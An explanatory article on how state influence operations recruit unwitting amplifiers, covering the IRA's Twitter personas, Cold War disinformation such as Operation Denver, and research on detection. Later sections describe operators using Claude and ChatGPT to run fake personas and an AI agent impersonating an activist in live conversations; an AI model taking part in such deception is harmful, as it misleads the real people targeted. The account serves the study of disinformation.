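# Unwitting amplifiers in state influence operations: how ordinary accounts become both targets and collaborators

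## What an unwitting amplifier is

An unwitting amplifier is a person who spreads the message of a covert influence operation without knowing who is behind it. Governments have relied on such people for decades. During the Cold War they were often journalists, but now anyone with a social media account can become one. An operator can open thousands of fake accounts, but a new account has no friends and no reputation, and its posts rarely reach many people unless real people share them.

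In October 2017 The Daily Beast reported that Jack Dorsey, then chief executive of Twitter (now X), had twice retweeted an account called @Crystal1Johnson. One tweet celebrated a humanitarian award that Harvard had given the singer Rihanna. The other included a photograph and began "Nobody is born a racist." Earlier that month the Russian news agency RBC had identified the account as a creation of the Internet Research Agency. Morris (2017), in *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Retweeted Alleged Russian Troll Account*, placed the embarrassment in the context of growing pressure on social media companies to root out impostors. A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Twitter CEO shared 17 tweets from Russian troll accounts* (2018), found that Dorsey had shared at least 17 tweets from such accounts between late 2016 and mid-2017.

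The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was an organisation in St Petersburg linked to the Russian government. Its staff worked in shifts, posting as invented people on topics their supervisors assigned. DiResta (2018), a researcher of online manipulation, told the US Senate's intelligence committee that the IRA's operation against Americans probably began in 2013. The operation continued through the 2016 election and grew on Instagram in 2017.

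### The accounts around an operation

An *influence operation* is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what a public says or believes. Platforms and researchers often call it an "information operation". The content need not be false, and neither of the tweets that The Daily Beast found on Dorsey's account contained an obvious lie. Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, whose laboratory has studied several such operations, says they commonly use accurate facts in misleading contexts and real photographs with wrong labels. In *Disinformation's Spread*, Starbird (2019) argues that what matters is how a post fits into the larger campaign.

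People working for the operation post through *operator accounts*, such as @Crystal1Johnson. There are many current examples. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published in October 2026, describes three sets of accounts that posed as US voters before the midterm elections. Graphika links them to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese operation.

An *organic account* is one that a person or group runs on their own behalf, whatever they share. Dorsey's account was still organic after the retweets. The label depends on who controls the account, so it can change overnight. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* concerns accounts on the social network Bluesky that a Russian operation took over. Such an account is an operator account while the hijackers control it, even though its history belongs to a real person.

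An *unwitting amplifier* is an organic account that spreads an operation's message without knowing its source. A *boosted account* is an organic account whose own posts the operators promote, whether or not it ever shares theirs. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, found that the IRA had retweeted one account in a network of conservative activists more than 1,140 times. This attention requires no action from the account's owner and does not imply wrongdoing. An account can be both an amplifier and boosted. A *bystander account* belongs to someone who discusses the same subject but does not spread the operation's message, and the operators leave its posts alone.

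These labels always refer to a particular operation. An account that amplified the IRA in 2016 may be a bystander to Spamouflage today.

Fake accounts can produce high sharing figures, so these figures alone don't show that real people were deceived. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by a commercial threat-analysis firm, describes a wave of posts in October 2026 from Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for cloning news sites. More than 50 fake personas posted, and over 1,000 other fake accounts then quoted those posts an estimated 150,000 times or more. Each post drew little authentic engagement. The operators ran all the quoting accounts, and the activity was mostly between their own accounts.

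Operators also use real people who share nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes how a Russia-linked operation built a sham research institute with ChatGPT's help and listed real experts there without their consent, including some of the Council's own. The experts' names gave the operation credibility, but the experts don't quite fit any category of account.

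### Bittman's unwitting agents

The idea of the unwitting helper comes from intelligence work, and particularly from Ladislav Bittman, a disinformation officer in the Czechoslovak secret service. According to the New York Times obituary, *Lawrence Martin-Bittman, 87, Master of Disinformation, Dies*, he went to Vienna in 1967, ostensibly as an embassy press attaché, and directed agents there, including Western European journalists. In 1968, angry at the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, he defected to the West, and later taught and wrote about disinformation as an academic.

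The journalists in Vienna were recruits, but Bittman's 1985 book *The KGB and Soviet Disinformation* also describes "unwitting agents", who helped without being recruited. As Starbird and colleagues summarise the method, an officer would send a reporter an anonymous tip that promised a scoop or suited what the reporter already believed. The reporter published it in good faith. One sensational article was often enough to interest other outlets, whose staff had even less chance of tracing the tip. The story needed what Bittman called a "rational core" of plausible, checkable material, to which the service could add half-truths and lies. Some of the false material was forged. A reviewer of Bittman's earlier book, *The Deception Game* (1972), mentions letters and documents that services faked and sent to prominent people or the mass media.

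Some unwitting helpers were present at the operation itself. In *Uncovering Operation NEPTUN, the Cold War's Most Daring Disinformation Campaign*, Rid (2020) describes a Czechoslovak television crew that went to a Bohemian lake in the spring of 1964 to film an underwater hunt for Nazi treasure, not knowing that the hunt was staged as part of an intelligence operation. Walton writes in *Cold War Disinformation* that the operation was meant to smear West German public figures with forged Nazi documents.

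The best-known case is the story that US scientists created AIDS. In July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the Soviet security service (KGB) used as a front, printed a letter from an anonymous "American scientist" who claimed that the Pentagon had produced the disease at Fort Detrick, an army research site in Maryland. The letter had little effect, but two years later the KGB tried again, and in a cable of 7 September 1985 it asked Bulgarian intelligence to help spread the claim abroad. The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, by the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, draws on that cable and also corrects the operation's name. The East German Stasi called it "Denver", and the name "Infektion", which many web pages use, does not appear in the files on AIDS that the two historians found.

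In October 1985 a Soviet weekly repeated the accusation and cited the *Patriot* as its evidence. The following summer a brochure by Jakob and Lilli Segal, two scientists in East Germany, circulated widely at a summit of non-aligned states in Harare. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) dates the accusation's first appearance in a major Western outlet, the British tabloid *Sunday Express*, to October 1986, and its high point to 30 March 1987, when the CBS Evening News briefly reported the Soviet allegations without comment. By October 1987, under pressure from Washington and with AIDS spreading at home, Moscow was backing away from the accusation.

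Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, treat the campaign as an early model of *narrative laundering*, in which operators plant a story and pass it through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and real people repeat it. They also cite a 2006 study in which as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS came from a US government laboratory. The KGB was not responsible for all of that belief. The Wilson Center historians point out that other theories of a US government role were already circulating in 1983, and that the KGB apparently took some of its untruths from sensational reports in the Western and international press. The KGB popularised the version that named Fort Detrick. Many of the people who took up the story had reasons of their own, including Africans who resented being blamed for the epidemic and Americans whom their government had treated badly.

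### From the press to the crowd

Bittman's helpers relayed material from the service to the public. On social media the public does the relaying itself, and Starbird, Arif and Wilson based their 2019 paper on that change. Their field studies how people cooperate through computers, and they asked its usual questions about disinformation, namely who does which part of the work and how the parts fit together. They complained that most descriptions of manipulation treated it as "something done to human crowds rather than something human crowds do." From three case studies, on US political activism, the Syrian war and conspiracy theories about mass shootings, they concluded that paid operators and sincere volunteers often carry on the same campaign without any agreement between them.

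Operators also pick up phrases and themes from the crowd and repeat them back to it. Starbird and colleagues see precedents well before the internet. Nazi Germany had a network of neighbourhood volunteers, the "Ring", who adapted national propaganda to local conditions. A shopkeeper carried more weight than a party member making the same point, because Germans knew that party members had to say the right things.

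In her *Nature* essay of the same year, Starbird called audiences "willing but unwitting collaborators" and suggested that unwitting agents might form the majority of participants in an effective campaign. The essay gives no count, and counting them would require a rule for who belongs to the campaign. Someone who held an opinion for years before an operation took it up is not obviously a collaborator. The 2019 paper calls "unwitting agents" a problematic term and offers "citizen marketers" as an alternative, which avoids the connotation of spying.

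### Knowledge, belief and money

One problem with the term "unwitting" is that it mixes together three questions: whether the person knows the source, whether they believe the message, and whether anyone pays them.

Older vocabularies mix the answers. The Daily Beast, in an article on Russian methods, separates "useful idiots", who help without realising it, from "fellow travelers", who sympathise with the ideology. The first label describes what people know and the second what they believe, so one person can easily be both. It is clearer to keep the questions apart and place people on each as a matter of degree:

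| | Knows the source? | Believes the message? | Receives payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupe | No | Usually, because the deception worked | No |
| Sincere believer | Often not | Yes, often from before the operation | No |
| Person who knows and does not care | Yes, or strongly suspects | Perhaps | No |
| Paid contributor | Sometimes; may know only a middleman | Perhaps | Yes |

Whether an amplifier is unwitting depends only on whether they know the source. A freelancer who writes for what looks like a small news site, unaware that a foreign intelligence service pays the fee, is unwitting despite taking the money. People who sincerely believe in a cause can also be unwitting. In *Disinformation*, written testimony to the US Senate, Rid (2017) observed that in the early 1980s a person could be an honest peace activist against NATO's missile plans and at the same time an unwitting agent of the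 Soviet cause. Such people were more useful to Moscow if they felt they held the moral high ground.

In the same testimony, Rid applies the term broadly, naming three unwitting agents of the 2016 campaign: WikiLeaks, Twitter, and the journalists who reported on hacked political documents while neglecting or ignoring where they came from. Neglecting differs from ignoring, because a reporter who never thought to ask about the source resembles the target of one of Bittman's tips, while one who had a good idea of the source and printed the story anyway belongs in the table's third row. CBS in 1987 is hard to classify for another reason. Its item summarised *Soviet* allegations, so the newsroom knew who was making the claim but may not have known that an intelligence service had manufactured it.

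Jakob Segal is harder still to classify. There is little doubt that he believed his claim that AIDS came from an American laboratory. He insisted on it until his death in 1995, and East Carolina University concludes that he seems to have meant it. The files only partly show whether he knew whom he was dealing with. The Stasi registered one or both of the Segals as "contact persons", a status that did not require them to know, though the Wilson Center historians think that Jakob, who had earlier dealings with both services, knew or could have guessed. A Stasi officer claimed that his service had drawn Segal to the subject, but Segal always said that he had started on his own. About 90 percent of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990, including the dossier on "Denver", so the question will probably stay open.

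### How anyone knows which accounts belonged to an operation

If researchers cannot tell from an archive what one scientist knew, they cannot tell from a retweet what the person who shared it knew. Dorsey's retweet of @Crystal1Johnson and an IRA employee's retweet of the same post look alike to an outsider.

Platforms see more, including the internet addresses and devices from which people log in and the phone numbers and e-mail addresses behind each account. If forty accounts that claim to belong to strangers in Ohio and Texas log in from the same few machines, the company's investigators can connect the accounts, and sometimes they can link the machines to a known organisation. They then attribute the accounts to an operation and remove them. Facebook's rule for such cases forbids *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, meaning groups of accounts that work together while misleading others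 about who they are. Starbird and colleagues explain that companies prefer to judge conduct because they do not want to rule on what is true. Platforms occasionally release the removed posts and accounts for study as a *takedown dataset*.

For the IRA this happened in stages. Journalists at RBC named accounts in October 2017. That November, Starbird's group published a paper on Twitter arguments about the Black Lives Matter movement. Shortly afterwards, the US House intelligence committee released a list of IRA accounts, and the researchers recognised several from their paper. Twitter later published the complete set of more than 3,000 accounts, about half of them active in English, with all their tweets.

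Such a dataset is the best evidence outsiders have, but they have to take much of it on trust. They cannot inspect the login records or see which accounts the investigators missed. Some IRA accounts and pages were still running when DiResta testified in August 2018. Researchers compare the operators with a *control group* of accounts they assume are outside the operation, but any such group may include accounts the investigators missed.

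Even the basic counts are easy to confuse. Twitter told the Senate in 2018 that it had identified 50,258 automated, Russian-linked accounts tweeting about the election, and it reported these separately from the IRA's accounts. ITPro's *Russian bots shared Trump's election tweets 500k times* merged the two groups. The article did quote Twitter's notice that it was e-mailing 677,775 people in the United States who had followed or engaged with IRA accounts, but it said these users had "believed, retweeted and quoted" the fake profiles. Twitter could not know what they believed, and someone who followed @Crystal1Johnson without sharing any posts could get the same e-mail as someone who had shared dozens.

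## How operators win the trust of ordinary accounts

The IRA's accounts had to build an audience from nothing. Their operators picked an existing community, imitated its members, made contact with them, gathered followers and then used the position they had gained. Later operations have followed much the same order, although some skip the slow steps by acquiring accounts that already have followers.

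The most detailed study of this process is *Engaging with others* (2020), by Linvill and Warren, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Linvill and Warren studied whom the IRA's accounts replied to and retweeted, and when, whereas earlier research had mostly looked at what the IRA wrote and how widely outsiders shared it. They used the takedown dataset that Twitter released in October 2018 and updated the following January, along with records from Social Studio, a commercial analytics service that had logged the accounts' follower numbers as they tweeted.

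### Choosing a community and imitating it

Linvill and Warren had already sorted the IRA's accounts by theme, and three types did almost all the replying and retweeting. "Right Trolls" posed as anti-immigrant Trump supporters. "Left Trolls" posed as people on the left, and many of the accounts they approached belonged to self-described Black activists. "Hashtag Gamers" joined hashtag games, in which Twitter users write jokes around a shared tag such as #IfThe80sNeverStopped.

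Each type of operator account sought out users similar to itself. The researchers compared the profile descriptions of operator accounts with those of the outsiders they replied to or retweeted, and found considerable overlap in the prominent words, although this is a rough measure.

Operators need more than the right words in a profile to pass as members of a community. *Disinformation, performed* (Xia, Lukito and colleagues, 2019) examines one Right Troll persona, Jenna Abrams, who was supposedly a young, white, conservative American woman. When journalists exposed the account in November 2017, it had more than 70,000 followers, the second-highest total of any English-language IRA account. The operators had also given Abrams a blog and accounts on Medium, Telegram and Gab. The researchers read 2,894 of the tweets and 45 blog posts, and divided the techniques into those that made Abrams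 seem a real and likeable person (authenticity) and those that made the persona sound like a conservative (cultural competence).

Much of what made the account seem authentic was small talk. Abrams wished people good morning, marked National Taco Day, posted puppy videos and hoped that Kim Kardashian would have twins. The account honoured veterans, announced that it had voted, and held at least three question-and-answer sessions with its followers. Three coders found news in 13 percent of the tweets, greetings, personal details or games in 12.5 percent, strongly emotional language in 10 percent, questions and appeals to followers in 7.9 percent, and references to American culture in 5.3 percent. A tweet could fall into several categories, but the shares add up to less than 50 percent, so at least half of the tweets fell into none of them.

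Abrams often mixed political material into the small talk. One greeting wished "my friends" a good Tuesday and reminded them that Obama would leave office in 416 days. The profile said, "I'm not pro-Trump. I am pro-common sense." Many of the tweets drew on what Xia and colleagues call a "deep story", in which liberals lack common sense and don't practise what they preach. Abrams seldom spelled this out. A typical joke put two facts or statements side by side and left readers to notice the supposed hypocrisy, which they could do only if they already knew the conservative argument. The account also used the left's hashtags, such as #FeelTheBern, to mock them. Readers who understood these jokes had reason to think that Abrams was one of them.

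Xia and colleagues argue that the two groups of techniques depended on each other. In their view, a likeable persona made followers quicker to trust the political messages, and was useful to the IRA only for spreading them. This is plausible, but the study did not measure the effect of either group of techniques. The researchers chose Abrams because the account had succeeded, and other IRA personas may have said good morning just as often without attracting followers.

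In *Russian Internet Research Agency Disinformation Activities on Tumblr*, Neill Hoch studied an IRA account called Lagonegirl and interviewed 13 Tumblr users. Lagonegirl posed as a left-wing Black woman who cared about social justice, and also shared jokes that appealed to millennials. The persona resembled the Left Trolls on Twitter, but the operators adapted its posts to Tumblr's conventions.

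Profile pictures also helped. Bastos and colleagues argue that the IRA used them to present its operators as ordinary citizens, whereas war propaganda traditionally shows the enemy as a stereotype.

### Making contact and gaining followers

The IRA relied on replies to introduce its accounts, in a first phase that Linvill and Warren call the introductory period. A new account's own posts can go unnoticed, but a reply appears beneath something people are already reading. Over the first 1,000 tweets of an average Left or Right Troll, replies to outsiders fell from about 15 percent of tweets to under 5 percent.

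All three types replied most heavily in the autumn of 2015. The Right Trolls had a second burst in the summer of 2016, while a new batch of their accounts, which had appeared at the start of that year, was still getting established. The other two types had no new batch and no second burst. This pattern fits the idea of an introductory phase, and it is good evidence that the replying depended on the age of the accounts rather than on the news.

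In Xia and colleagues' data, 83 percent of the Abrams account's replies date from 2015, and many of them went to mainstream news organisations or well-known politicians. That year the account also used general hashtags that strangers were likely to come across, such as #isis and #obama, and only later turned to more original ones. The IRA as a whole replied to somewhat less prominent accounts, which had fewer followers than those that ordinary people replied to when they tweeted about the election.

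The second phase, growth, lasted until about August 2016. The accounts now wrote their own posts and retweeted outsiders in roughly equal numbers, and they replied less and less. Average follower counts rose throughout for all three types. The medians rose more slowly, especially among Left Trolls, so a minority of accounts probably gained many of the new followers.

*Assembling the Networks and Audiences of Disinformation*, a study of the IRA's successful Twitter accounts, found that enclaves of real partisans helped build the accounts' followings by retweeting them. Those partisans were already unwitting amplifiers, even when the post they shared was a joke rather than propaganda. A large following can then attract more followers, because it makes an account look credible to new readers.

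In *How Russia's Internet Research Agency Built its Disinformation Campaign*, Dawson and Innes identified three tactics the IRA used to extend its reach in Europe: buying accounts, "follower fishing" and switching narratives. Linvill and Warren noticed that many accounts in the English-language operation had sat idle for years before they started tweeting. An account's creation date is therefore a poor guide to when the persona came into use.

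### Speaking as an insider and boosting others

Once a community accepts an account, the account's operators can criticise the community's leaders from within. On 2 August 2017, at least 11 IRA accounts called for the dismissal of H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser at the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes this as an inside attack because the accounts posed as conservatives loyal to Trump. One of them, @TEN_GOP, claimed to be the unofficial Twitter account of Tennessee Republicans and had more than 140,000 followers. It asked them to retweet if they thought McMaster should go, a request that would have carried little weight with them if it had come from a Democrat.

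For most of the preceding year, though, the IRA had largely been promoting other people. Linvill and Warren call this third phase the amplification period. It began in mid-September 2016 for the Right Trolls and in early October for the Left Trolls, and retweets of outsiders made up more than 90 percent of their output during it. Activity jumped on 6 October, the Left Trolls' busiest day of the campaign. Linvill and Warren had suggested in earlier work that the IRA chose the date to stir up left-wing users who already distrusted Hillary Clinton, shortly before the release of e-mails from her campaign chairman, John Podesta. Their three-phase account does not depend on that explanation. The heavy retweeting continued until May 2017, when many of the accounts stopped. Hashtag Gamers never entered this phase. They tweeted less and less during 2017 and stopped in July.

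Between October 2016 and May 2017 the IRA retweeted more than 100,000 different outside accounts, some of them repeatedly. To find out whether its choices were unusual, Linvill and Warren compared these accounts with those people normally retweet in political conversation. For the comparison, they drew 200,000 random retweets from a collection of 2 million tweets that non-IRA accounts had posted in the first week of October 2016 and that mentioned "Trump" or "Clinton". The accounts the IRA retweeted had fewer followers, had tweeted less and were less likely to be verified by Twitter. They generally shared the politics of the persona that retweeted them. Words such as "author", "host" and "radio" were also more prominent in their profiles than in the IRA's own, which suggests that some belonged to minor media figures.

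In this phase, real users go from reading and sometimes sharing an operator's messages to writing the messages that the operator retweets. They write in good faith and in the community's own idiom. Even if the platform later removes the operator's account, the original post remains, with a real author who can defend it. The attention may also encourage that author to post more. Linvill and Warren think the IRA retweeted sympathetic accounts to make them more active and more prominent.

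The purpose is still an inference from behaviour. Retweeting is also the easiest way to produce many messages, as Linvill and Warren acknowledge, and an employee under pressure to post more might choose it for that reason alone. Amplification also may not have been the goal of the earlier phases. It came last partly because so many accounts stopped posting in May 2017, and the IRA might have had other plans for them. The accounts still active in August wrote their own posts against McMaster.

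The comparison with ordinary retweets has weaknesses too. The random sample covers one week and only tweets that named a candidate, whereas the IRA retweeted people over a much longer period and on other subjects, which could explain part of the difference in size. The follower counts for both groups date from January 2019, more than two years after the sampled week. By then 13 percent of the accounts that the IRA had retweeted were no longer available, and the researchers could not calculate the equivalent loss in the random sample. The study counts any operator account missing from Twitter's list as an outsider, so a few of the supposed real users may have been IRA employees. It also covers only one operation, which others may not have copied.

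### What language models change

The IRA needed shifts of employees to keep its personas in character. A language model can now do much of that work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. The operator gave each persona its own political leanings and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write its comments in the appropriate language. Operators had used AI to write posts before, but Anthropic identified as new the use of Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post by someone else. Employees had made such choices in the IRA's introductory and growth phases.

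The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Anthropic does not say how many of the people behind those accounts replied or came to trust a persona. The operator promoted mostly moderate views over a long period and was not trying to go viral, and none of the content did. The narratives matched what Anthropic expects from state-affiliated campaigns, but it could not confirm that a state was involved.

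Researchers have no good way to measure this kind of slow cultivation. Companies usually rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far content spreads across platforms and into wider public attention. A persona that has earned the trust of thirty people in a local group would score low on it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, quotes Anthropic's call for additional measures based on relationships and integration into communities.

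Some operators have described their aims in their own paperwork. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans in the dispute over data centres and had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports. According to OpenAI's summary, a report about Facebook emphasised "real, trustworthy and daily life personas". The operators planned to establish these personas with a mixture of lifestyle posts, current affairs, commentary and professional content, then have the accounts interact with one another so that the promotion of a message looked spontaneous. The people behind Jenna Abrams were using a similar method in 2015.

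The same group tried to influence what a real person said. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, the operators drafted messages to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now living in the US, encouraging discussion of the failures of American policy. OpenAI considers this a new tactic. It follows the same logic as the IRA's retweets, since the criticism would come from someone with a genuine history and audience. However, the work reports are evidence only of what the operators intended, and most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no visible response.

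Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) quotes another internal document, from an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood that ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. Anthropic links the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operators described the network's "independence", its apparent lack of connection to the officials paying for it, as its "greatest strategic asset".

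Anthropic also describes a platform, sold by a company in Istanbul, that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and mainly targeted Malaysia. The software made each account behave like an ordinary one for a while before it joined a campaign. This automates part of what the IRA's staff did by hand in 2015, although it is much easier to make an account look established than to build relationships with other users.

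Another operator exploited the trust that a real person had already earned. A network that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, cloned an activist's Telegram account. An AI agent read roughly 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn their writing style, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They had no reason to check its credentials because they thought they already knew the person. The case involves an opposition movement rather than a state, but a state could use the same method.

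AI can also give a persona a face and a voice. The Russia-linked campaign that the Council on Foreign Relations examined often used AI-generated profile photographs and short videos in which an invented person spoke to the camera. Some viewers may not mind that the person is artificial. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) found more than 300 channels and accounts in which AI-generated presenters, or deepfakes of real commentators, discussed world affairs. These attracted subscribers, some of whom left comments and questions, although most of the YouTube videos carried a label disclosing the AI. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators and suspect that some only wanted advertising money or other income from views, so the case is better evidence about audiences than about influence operations.

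Operators still need to build a following, as the IRA did in its second phase, even when AI writes their posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and their wording differed, but OpenAI reasonably concludes that the size of each account's following mattered more than the use of AI.

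The models also could not do the whole job alone, at least in the earlier tests. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model needed substantial human direction and could not manage personas and networks effectively on its own. With its full safety training, it refused the task from the start. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the finding about the model's limited abilities may already be out of date.

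### Imitations that fail

Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, had access to the same technology in 2026, but its American personas would have convinced few Americans. Graphika had already caught the operation posing as US voters before the 2024 presidential election. In the three sets of accounts Graphika found before the 2026 midterms, the personas were inconsistent. One account posted both for and against Trump and also supported the American Communist Party. Another presented itself as a Trump supporter and promoted a conservative persona named Josiah Taylor, but had previously focused on the war in Gaza. Posts in all three sets contained the wide punctuation marks that a Chinese-language keyboard produces.

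The Abrams account complained about the same people in the same tone for two years, so a reader who looked through its history would have found a consistent, if unpleasant, personality. The Spamouflage accounts' histories contradicted their profiles, and Graphika found that most engagement with their posts came from within each network.

Russian operators have made similar mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. They had it write replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the channel of a supposed research institute. One user also made the logo for a Telegram channel that posed as an American news outlet. The channel's profile promised readers, in garbled English, "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

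The evidence does not isolate poor imitation as the reason these accounts failed. Many operations with fluent text also reach almost nobody. One Spamouflage-linked account, SpeedySMM, has about 13,700 followers and regularly draws responses from real users, despite the tell-tale punctuation. It replaced an account that X had removed, and its profile refers to the old account and asks people to follow the new one.

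The operators did not have to win the followers of Coolture, the account with the largest audience in Graphika's findings. It was a page about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers, and it lay dormant from 2022 to 2024. Graphika thinks someone bought, hijacked or otherwise repurposed it. Its followers, who presumably signed up for Philippine culture, now receive posts about American politics.

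## How ordinary accounts pass on and rework the message

Followers extend an operation's reach only when they pass on its posts or add to them. The simplest way is to retweet a post unchanged. Some followers quote it and add a comment, which may turn a hint into an accusation. Others supply material the operators never had, such as a photograph from their own polling station or a story about a relative. The operators can see which versions attract attention and repeat those. Researchers know this process mainly from Twitter, which for years let them collect posts in bulk and trace who had retweeted whom.

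### Six million retweets

Starbird and colleagues counted about 300 IRA accounts that posed as either Black activists or white conservatives. These accounts wrote roughly a third of the IRA's English-language tweets but received 85 percent of its English-language retweets, or 18.5 million. The IRA's imitation local news outlets and hashtag-game accounts received the rest.

The most retweeted account was @TEN_GOP, which claimed to speak for Tennessee Republicans. Symantec's *Twitterbots* reports that it tweeted 10,794 times and received 6,000,296 retweets, more than 550 per tweet. Only 1,850 of those retweets came from other accounts in the takedown dataset. @Crystal1Johnson, which Dorsey retweeted, came second with nearly 3.8 million. Symantec's 20 most retweeted English-language accounts alone add up to about 20.3 million retweets, which is more than the 18.5 million given by Starbird and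 colleagues. The two groups must have counted differently, so dividing TEN_GOP's total by 18.5 million would not give a reliable share.

The figure of 1,850 shows that the IRA's other known accounts did not manufacture TEN_GOP's popularity, even though Symantec classed 3,713 of the 3,836 accounts in the dataset as auxiliary, meaning they were used mainly to retweet. By contrast, the posts of the Doppelgänger personas of 2026 circulated mostly among the operators' own accounts.

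The other 5,998,446 retweets did not necessarily come from real people. Some may have come from IRA accounts that Twitter missed, or from fake accounts belonging to another operation or to a firm that sells retweets. Symantec says only that many of the retweets could have come from genuine users.

Some outside accounts also retweeted automatically. To estimate how many, Badawy, Addawood and colleagues (*Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign*, 2018) took a random sample of 200,000 users who had retweeted IRA accounts during 2016 and ran it through Botometer, which scores how automated an account looks. About 5 percent of the users they classed as liberal and about 11 percent of those they classed as conservative scored above the threshold for a bot. More than 84,000 accounts could not be scored, and if Twitter had already suspended many of them, the true shares were probably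 higher. But these bots were not necessarily operator accounts, because ordinary activists automate their accounts too.

Retweet counts also don't measure how many people retweeted. In the same study, 720,558 users retweeted IRA accounts about 3.5 million times over the year, or nearly five times each on average. Most of TEN_GOP's retweets probably came from accounts that real people ran, but nobody can say exactly how many.

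*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) measures what share of the retweets an account receives comes from a coordinated group, which makes it easier to compare TEN_GOP with other accounts. If the known IRA accounts are the group, TEN_GOP's share is about 0.0003. In the war data, some accounts relied heavily on coordinated groups, while others, such as the commentator Jackson Hinkle, also drew many retweets from a broader audience. "Coordinated" describes how the group behaves and does not imply that a state directs it. The measure has the same weakness as Symantec's figure, since it counts everyone the researchers did not place in the group as the broader audience.

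Not every operation matched TEN_GOP's success. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) estimates how far messages would travel from coordinated accounts, using a model in which each user who shares a message has some chance of passing it to the next. The estimates differed greatly among state-backed campaigns from several countries. Some campaigns' accounts were at least as well placed to spread a message as the most central accounts in the network. These are model estimates, though, and offer little evidence about why anyone would want to share the message.

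### Both sides of #BlackLivesMatter

Ordinary accounts do more of the work in some operations than in others. Starbird, Arif and Wilson describe three cases, which they call orchestrated, cultivated and emergent, although each case has elements of all three.

The IRA's part in arguments about the Black Lives Matter movement was the most tightly organised. The researchers mapped who retweeted whom in 2016 tweets about the movement and about shootings. The accounts fell into two clusters, one for the movement and one against it, and IRA accounts were active in both. Starbird says in Axios' *Human actors are changing the spread of disinformation*, a report on a talk at Stanford University, that in a few cases the operators were visibly arguing with themselves.

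The people who retweeted the IRA acted without direction, unlike its staff, who worked under supervisors in St Petersburg. The movement was about 18 months old when the IRA first tweeted its hashtag. Its supporters already had opinions and contacts, and they presumably shared the IRA's posts because the posts resembled others they were sharing. The IRA had further aims for them, including reducing their support for Hillary Clinton. In rare cases, its staff also contacted activists directly and worked with them, for example on street protests.

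On the conservative side, the IRA found a network that Americans had already built for amplification. The Patriotic Journalist Network (PJNET), active since at least 2014, gave members online tools for tweeting the same messages, especially image memes, so that the messages would appear to spread spontaneously. Members put #PJNET in their profiles, which helped with recruitment, and followed one another back.

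IRA accounts tweeted the hashtag more than 10,000 times, mostly by retweeting outsiders who had used it. The PJNET account that they retweeted more than 1,140 times followed at least seven IRA accounts in return. Once a member shared an IRA post, it could spread through connections the group had built for its own campaign. PJNET also shows why bot scores are hard to interpret. Some of its members' tweets were automated, so a detector might flag an account owned by a sincere American conservative.

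### The campaign against the White Helmets

In the second case, sincere activists spread most of the accusations against Syria Civil Defence, known as the White Helmets. This volunteer rescue group worked in rebel-held areas during the Syrian civil war, with money from the United States, Britain and other governments. Its members filmed the aftermath of air strikes by the Syrian government and its ally Russia. Critics online accused them of being terrorists and of staging chemical attacks, and Russian and Iranian state media carried the same accusations.

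For *Cross-platform Information Operations*, Wilson and Starbird (2021) collected 913,028 English-language tweets about the group, posted by 218,302 accounts between May 2017 and June 2018. Retweets again divided most of the accounts into two camps. Starbird and colleagues report that the critics outnumbered the supporters by about 40 percent and produced about three times as much content. The most active critics were not bots and did not appear to be mainly paid staff. Many had come from the anti-war movement or pro-Palestinian activism. According to Axios, Starbird described the people posting as "sincere believers".

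In one effective routine, an activist who found a tweet praising the White Helmets would quote it and tag a list of allies. The allies then retweeted the activist and sent critical replies to the original author, who could experience this as harassment. Newcomers could learn the routine by watching it, so no one had to give an order. The activists also used smaller platforms in case the large ones removed their material.

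The state-run outlets mostly supported people who were already campaigning, for instance by interviewing them on air. A tightly connected network of websites copied articles critical of the group from one another, often word for word. Some of these sites addressed the left and others patriots or military veterans, so readers with different politics could find the same accusation on a site that seemed meant for them.

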